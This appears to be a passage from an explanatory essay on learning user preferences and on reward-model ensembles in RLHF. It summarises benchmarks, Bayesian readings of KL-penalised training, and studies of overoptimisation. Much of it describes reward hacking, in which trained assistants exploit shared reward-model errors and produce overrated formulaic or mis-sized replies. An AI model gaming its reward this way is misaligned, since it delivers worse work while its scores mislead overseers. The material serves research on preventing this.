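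The best of 25 language models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, which can happen because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the conversations. When the preference had changed, 29% of wrong answers matched the old preference, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. Accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. Both differences appeared in all 25 models, but they are small, so most of the errors must have other causes.

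In a smaller but more informative test, Li and colleagues gave two of the newest models only the conversations relevant to each of 200 questions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated her new preference raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. The models could often apply a new preference if she stated it, but not if they had to infer it. Tools that search the history didn't help either, since a conversation about a promotion, for example, is unlikely to mention styles of discussion.

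It isn't clear how much a learner should infer from a life event. In a survey of 160 people by the same researchers, only 17.5% of planned events led to large changes in several related preferences. A Bayesian who knew only that an event had happened would therefore usually keep the old estimate, which would count as an error on the benchmark whenever the preference had changed. But the models often had more evidence than the event itself. When human annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority picked the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases. Later conversations often expressed the new preference too, and in two of the three sets of histories, the models did worse when the new preference came up more often than the old one.

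*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model asks the user when it is unsure of a preference, which a multiple-choice test can't show. It uses conversations in which a preference is established, uncertain or revised. For example, a user's preference for savoury food becomes uncertain when she mentions that she has been exploring bakeries, and is revised when she later says she has come to enjoy sweet things. In a survey, people favoured a reply that acted directly on the original preference in 90% of cases when it was established, 9% when it was uncertain and 6% when it was revised. The table gives averages for eight language models.

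| Preference | Picks a suitable reply from four | Writes a suitable reply | Writes a reply that mainly acts on the original preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90% | 83% | 83% |
| Uncertain | 82% | 37% | 59% |
| Revised | 84% | 48% | 52% |

Picking a suitable reply was easier because two of the four were suitable. Even so, the models mostly failed to choose the right approach themselves, such as asking a question or hedging, although they took it 95% of the time when the researchers told them to.

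Similarly, probes of four smaller models' activations could identify whether a preference was established, uncertain or revised with 80.5% accuracy, against 33% by chance. But removing or amplifying that signal hardly changed the models' replies so, as with the answer-trained flight model, the information didn't seem to guide behaviour. Dey and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning on a single combined score for their replies, which raised the share of suitable replies from 48% to 55.5%. Adding a reward for internally representing the approach that people prefer in each situation raised it to 65.5%. This taught the models when to ask or hedge, but didn't give them an explicit distribution over what the user wants. Language models played the users and judged the replies, so real users might respond differently.

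A preference can also stay the same but not apply in a particular situation. *PairPref* (2026) pairs two situations with the same preference and request, where the assistant should follow the preference in one and set it aside in the other. The assistant must get both right, so it fails if it always follows the preference or always ignores it. A specialist that is inactive outside its own cases would make this distinction by design, provided someone had defined those cases correctly.

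The models in these conversations have to infer what has changed from the text they are given. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) instead keeps training a model on its exchanges with a user. When a simulated user's taste in writing style changed, the model dropped the old style and adopted the new one. In another test, a model learned three compatible preferences in turn, over 500 interactions each, without losing the earlier ones. In both tests, training changed the model's dispositions, which are like the first booking assistant's habit of booking flights. The training rewards the right style whatever the model has inferred about the user's reasons, so the results don't show that the model could reinterpret old feedback if the user explained those reasons.

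## Ensembles of reward models under optimisation

Developers of chat assistants usually train them to score well on a reward model, because they can't ask people to judge every reply. Researchers have done this with one reward model and with several, which provides the most direct experimental comparison between a single learned objective and a collection.

### From choices to scores

When raters choose between two itineraries for the same request, the reward model gives the itineraries scores r₁ and r₂, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between the scores into a prediction:

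P(rater picks the first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If the gap is 0, the model predicts an even split. If the gap is 1, it predicts that 73% of raters will pick the higher-scoring itinerary, and if the gap is 3, it predicts 95%. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the log loss on the raters' actual picks. The network is usually a language model with a new final layer that produces one number instead of predicting the next word.

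A single score leaves out much of what the raters could have told the developers. If half of them strongly prefer the flight and the other half strongly prefer the coach, the gap between the two scores that best fits their choices is 0, the same as if no rater had a preference. The choices also don't record how sure each rater was. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that a preference of 51% and a preference of 99% get the same label.

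A score can also depend on chance differences in training. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, then used them to score one answer to a question about who created Superman. The scores varied widely, which developers who had trained only one model would not have seen.

### Training with a penalty as Bayesian inference

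An assistant trained only to raise its score can drift far from the kind of text that raters judged. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

E[r] − β · KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ gives the original model's probabilities for each reply, π gives those of the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the measure used earlier to compare a hypothesis with the truth. The π that maximises this quantity is

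π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, exp(r/β) serves as the evidence, and the trained model approximates the posterior. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains that maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the trained model to this posterior, a method known as variational inference.

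Suppose the booking assistant originally recommends the flight 20% of the time, the train 50% and the coach 30%, and the reward model scores them 2, 1 and 0.

| | Flight | Train | Coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| After training, β = 10 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| After training, β = 1 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| After training, β = 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 |

These are probabilities of recommending each trip, not probabilities about what the user wants, as in an assistance game. The calculation takes the scores as given, so a trained assistant may recommend the flight 99.99% of the time because of a score that a second reward model would contradict. Korbak's result therefore shows that this kind of training has a Bayesian form, but not that the assistant has a belief about anyone's values that it could correct.

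Penalising distance from the original model may do less in practice than the formula suggests. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty lets developers get a higher score from the learned reward model at the same distance, but no more true reward. Stopping training early works about as well.

### How scores and quality come apart

Training an assistant on a learned score usually improves its replies at first. If training goes on long enough, the score keeps rising while the quality of the replies falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

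Part of the reason is that looking for high scores also finds errors in the scores. Suppose the assistant generates many equally good itineraries, and the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 10 itineraries will be overrated by about 1.5 points on average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 by about 3.2. Training searches more thoroughly, because the assistant learns which kinds of itinerary the reward model overrates and produces more of them.

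Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement so they could study the problem without asking people to judge every reply. This "gold" model labelled pairs of replies, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. The researchers then trained an assistant on a small model's score and tracked the gold score. The small model's score typically kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall.

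A KL penalty slows this down without correcting the errors behind it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) add in *Helping or Herding?* that developers want the assistant to depart from the original model when they can be confident the change is an improvement. An ensemble might show when that confidence is justified.

### Three models, three answers

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median. In the table below, λ is 0.5, and answer C is worthless even though all three models score it highly.

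| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| Answer B | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.33 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.47 |
| Answer C | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.00 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.00 |

The mean and the median rank B above A, while the other two rules do the reverse. The variance penalty ranks A higher whenever λ is above about 0.19. The cautious rules avoid a bad answer if models 1 and 2 have overrated B, but they reject a good one if model 3 has underrated it. None of the rules protects against C.

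The rules also require scores that are comparable across models. Raters compare answers to the same request, so their picks determine only the gaps between those answers' scores. Adding 3 to all of Model 3's scores for this request would not change how well it predicts the picks. But B would then have the higher minimum, 3.0 against A's 2.0, and the variance penalty would also favour B. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent such shifts by adding a small term in training that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

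Hahami and colleagues show that the three rules Coste and colleagues compared are versions of one formula:

combined score = −β · ln(average of exp(−r/β))

This gives the mean when β is very large and approaches the minimum as β approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For answer B, it gives 2.25 when β is 10, 1.47 when β is 1 and 0.61 when β is 0.1, while A stays close to 2 throughout. The variance rule is less reliable at more cautious settings, where β is small. When β is 0.1, it scores B at −6.3, far below the lowest score any model gave it. Small ensembles also estimate variance poorly, and with five members the typical error is about 71% of the true variance.

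The formula comes from imagining an adversary who can make the rewards worse than the ensemble suggests but pays a cost for departing from its estimates. Without the adversary, the same Bayesian reading of training gives

combined score = β · ln(average of exp(r/β))

This rule raises the scores of uncertain answers. With β at 1, B gets 2.91 and A still gets 2.00. An ordinary expected utility maximiser with no more evidence to come would use the mean, as the booking assistant did with its average utility function. So Bayesian uncertainty alone doesn't make a system avoid answers that its models disagree about. The caution comes from the added assumption that something will exploit the models' errors. This assumption seems fair here, since training an assistant on the models' score does exploit their errors. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, so it's unclear whether their formula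 works better than choosing λ by trial and error.

### Five copies with different seeds

In an early test of ensembles in 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving used disagreement among reward models to decide which examples people should label next. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reports that this worked no better than choosing examples at random, and that the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they had all started from the same pretrained language model.

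Coste and colleagues got better results a year later, when they used ensembles to make training more cautious. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its labels had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same labels from 46,000 prompts. The members differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of their training data. In half of the experiments, they also reversed 25% of the labels, because human raters disagree at about that rate.

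The simplest test was best-of-n sampling, in which the assistant writes n answers and returns the one with the highest score. With n as high as 12,500, all three rules beat the average single reward model by about 30% on the gold score, and by about 75% when some labels were wrong. With some labels wrong, taking the mean still led to overoptimisation, but taking the minimum or penalising variance did not.

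Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning, where the two cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the assistant's final quality. Ensembles also improved results beyond the gains from larger reward models and more data.

Ensembles would probably work less well with real raters than they did in these experiments. Randomly reversed labels don't favour any particular kind of answer, so they cause few shared errors among the members. Real raters may consistently prefer long or confident answers, and every member trained on their choices can learn that preference.

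Later work in 2024 tried to reduce the compute that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three separate final layers on one shared network, so the ensemble's members had most of their weights in common, and found less overoptimisation than with a single reward model. Alexandre Ramé and colleagues developed WARM, which averages the weights of several trained reward models to produce one network that takes no more compute to run than a single model. But this network gives only one score for each answer, so developers can no longer see where the original models disagreed.

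### Errors that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether ensemble members are more independent when they start from different pretrained models. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each one, again with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant and writing summaries faithful to an article.

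On ordinary test data, the 25 models were about equally accurate, with a standard deviation of around one percentage point or less. They disagreed much more about answers that had been selected for a high score. When two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time in the Reddit and assistant tasks. When one model picked an answer, models with the same pretraining also overrated it, while those with different pretraining scored it significantly lower. Larger models showed the same gap. The preference data therefore didn't fully determine how the models scored unusual answers, and random differences in pretraining affected those scores.

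Ensembles of five models with different pretraining beat ensembles with shared pretraining, and both beat single models. Taking the minimum score was generally worse than the other rules for combining scores, although it had worked well for Coste and colleagues. Hahami and colleagues think this can happen because the minimum ignores all the scores except the lowest.

Even in the most varied ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. Assistants trained for helpfulness used the same formulaic layout too often. Summaries became too short when the aim was accuracy and too long when the aim was general quality. In each case, the models all rewarded the fault, and training made it worse.

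Afrin and Shihab worked out how much a shared error limits an ensemble. If J members have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent members.

| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.9 | 2.0 |

In their own tests, four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones.

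Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the models share. Answer C's scores of 4.0, 4.1 and 3.9 fit a true quality of 4 with almost no error, but they fit a true quality of 0 equally well if every model makes an error of about 4. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the members' scores can detect a shared error without an outside measure of quality or further assumptions. Averaging doesn't remove this error, and a search can exploit it. Afrin and Shihab also prove an upper limit on how far the selected answer is overrated, which grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers searched. Going from 16 answers to 256 raises that limit by 41%.

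They also had five reward models choose among 32 answers that a small language model had written to each of 120 school maths problems. Picking the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, though about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. Using five models instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on average and reduced how much the chosen answers were overrated. None of the other rules, including the minimum, the variance penalty and weights based on the correlations, clearly beat the plain mean. The experiment covered one task and used a weak model to write the answers, so the exact figures may not carry over to other tasks.

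Maths problems have an answer key, which can expose an error that all the models share. For open-ended prompts, Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from outside the ensemble that might have served as a check. The two models' rankings had a correlation of −0.21, so answers that one ranked higher tended slightly to be ranked lower by the other. Questions about what people value are more like the open-ended prompts than the maths problems.

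### Newer uses of uncertainty

Banerjee and colleagues penalise the assistant more for moving towards uncertain answers, rather than lowering those answers' scores. Their method multiplies the penalty for departing from the original model by the variance of the scores. For answers A and B above, the variances are 0.007 and 1.72, so the penalty for raising B's probability by a given factor is about 260 times the penalty for raising A's by the same factor.

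They trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small language model, with this method and 80 with the usual penalty. An ensemble of ten reward models provided the variances, and a larger reward model scored the results. Average reward did not differ significantly between the two groups, but only 5% of the copies trained with this method ended up worse than the original model, compared with 29% of those trained with the usual penalty.

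In six other tests, large language models gave a range of scores for each answer, and the risk fell by 5 to 29 points. Those tests defined the true reward as the middle of the range, which rules out errors that all the scores share. The theory behind the method similarly assumes that each score is the truth plus random noise with an average of zero.

In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) treat the members of an ensemble as rival hypotheses and weight them by Bayes' rule. Their reward model scores partial solutions to reasoning problems by estimating the chance that the final answer will be correct. They can check an estimate by finishing the solution several times and counting the correct answers.

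Suppose three members of an ensemble estimate the chance of success at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two of four attempts succeed. The plain mean of the estimates is 0.6. Bayes' rule gives the members weights of 0.07, 0.52 and 0.40, which lowers the combined estimate to 0.50. A second step shifts weight towards the lower estimates, because the model that finishes the solution may be weaker than the one that supplied the training data. A moderate shift lowers the estimate to 0.44. No attempts are available for a new problem, so another small network learns to predict which members will be reliable on it.

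On four sets of problems with images, this reduced the average Brier score, a measure of error in probability estimates, from 0.209 to 0.173. Picking the best of 16 solutions with the new scores raised accuracy from 55.0% to 56.5%. Removing either step made the results worse. Each member's weight depends on the case and on how well that member has predicted similar cases, so this ensemble is closer to the specialist algorithm than the earlier ones are. But it learns those weights from solutions known to be right or wrong.

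The reward model in *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) is closer to a set of specialists. In selected layers, it has eight "experts", which start as copies of the same component. One is always active. For each piece of text, the model also activates two, four or six of the other seven, so these can specialise. After training, Fu and Xue merge the eight into one component, with three quarters of the weight on the expert that was always active.

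An assistant trained on the merged model usually reached higher gold scores than assistants trained on ordinary ensembles or with weight averaging. Its gold score still fell after peaking, but stayed well above the score from a single ordinary reward model. The comparison with the single model somewhat favours the merged model, because the single model predicted only 44.6% of people's choices about helpfulness, which is worse than guessing. The merged model predicted 57.6% and the ensembles about 55%.

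Merging also removes what made the experts resemble specialists, since all eight then affect every answer, including those outside their subjects. In the version with six active experts, the gold score peaked higher with the merged model but then declined, while with unmerged experts it generally kept rising.

Some researchers estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, replace the fixed score with a probability distribution. Their model explains each score as a sum of a few hidden, non-negative factors, and represents uncertainty about both how strongly an answer shows each factor and how much that factor counts. They report less overoptimisation than with strong alternatives.

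Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measure the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would turn an above-average answer into a below-average one, or the reverse. For each answer, they divide the gap between its score and the average score by its distance from the average answer in the model's internal features. Suppose two answers both score 0.5 above average, but one is 1 unit from the average answer and the other is 10. A change of 0.5 would reverse the first judgement, but a change of only 0.05 would reverse the second, so training gives the second answer less influence. In most tests, the resulting assistants won more comparisons than those trained with several other methods, including an ensemble with a variance penalty.

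So part of an ensemble's benefit comes from trusting the reward score less where the data don't determine it, which doesn't require several models.

### Rival estimates of one quantity

In nearly all these experiments, every ensemble member estimates the same quantity from the same data, and most members start from the same language model. If two members score an answer differently, at least one is wrong. The members are therefore like the rival hypotheses "fast" and "cheap", whereas the models of work trips and holidays could both be right.

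Taking the minimum reward across the ensemble is reasonable when any member might be the correct one. It would be a bad way to combine the work and holiday models, because a low reward from the holiday model could rule out an expensive flight to a meeting, where that model shouldn't apply.

Agreement within an ensemble can conceal conflict between raters. In the example of raters split between the flight and the coach, all five members would learn a gap near 0 between the two options' scores, and so would agree with one another. Similarly, if no rater had seen emissions figures, every member could score the long flight highly, and a cautious rule would accept the flight, as it accepts answer C.

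Defenders of a single objective can cite much of this evidence, because the assistant always maximises one combined score and does better when that score reflects uncertainty about what people want. The results count against trusting a single estimate, which the assistance game was also meant to avoid. They also lend some support to using a collection of partial models, because several imperfect models were usually safer to optimise than one, and more so when they had less in common.

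The experiments don't test the larger claim for collections. A test would need members trained on different matters, such as price, comfort and emissions, that could abstain outside their subjects and gain or lose influence according to their record. Developers would also need to be able to add a member when the existing ones all missed something. Fu and Xue use specialised experts but don't track their records, and Qiao and colleagues track their members' records but never let them abstain. A test with real values would also require a way to score those records, and the booking assistant has no set of correct answers to score them against.
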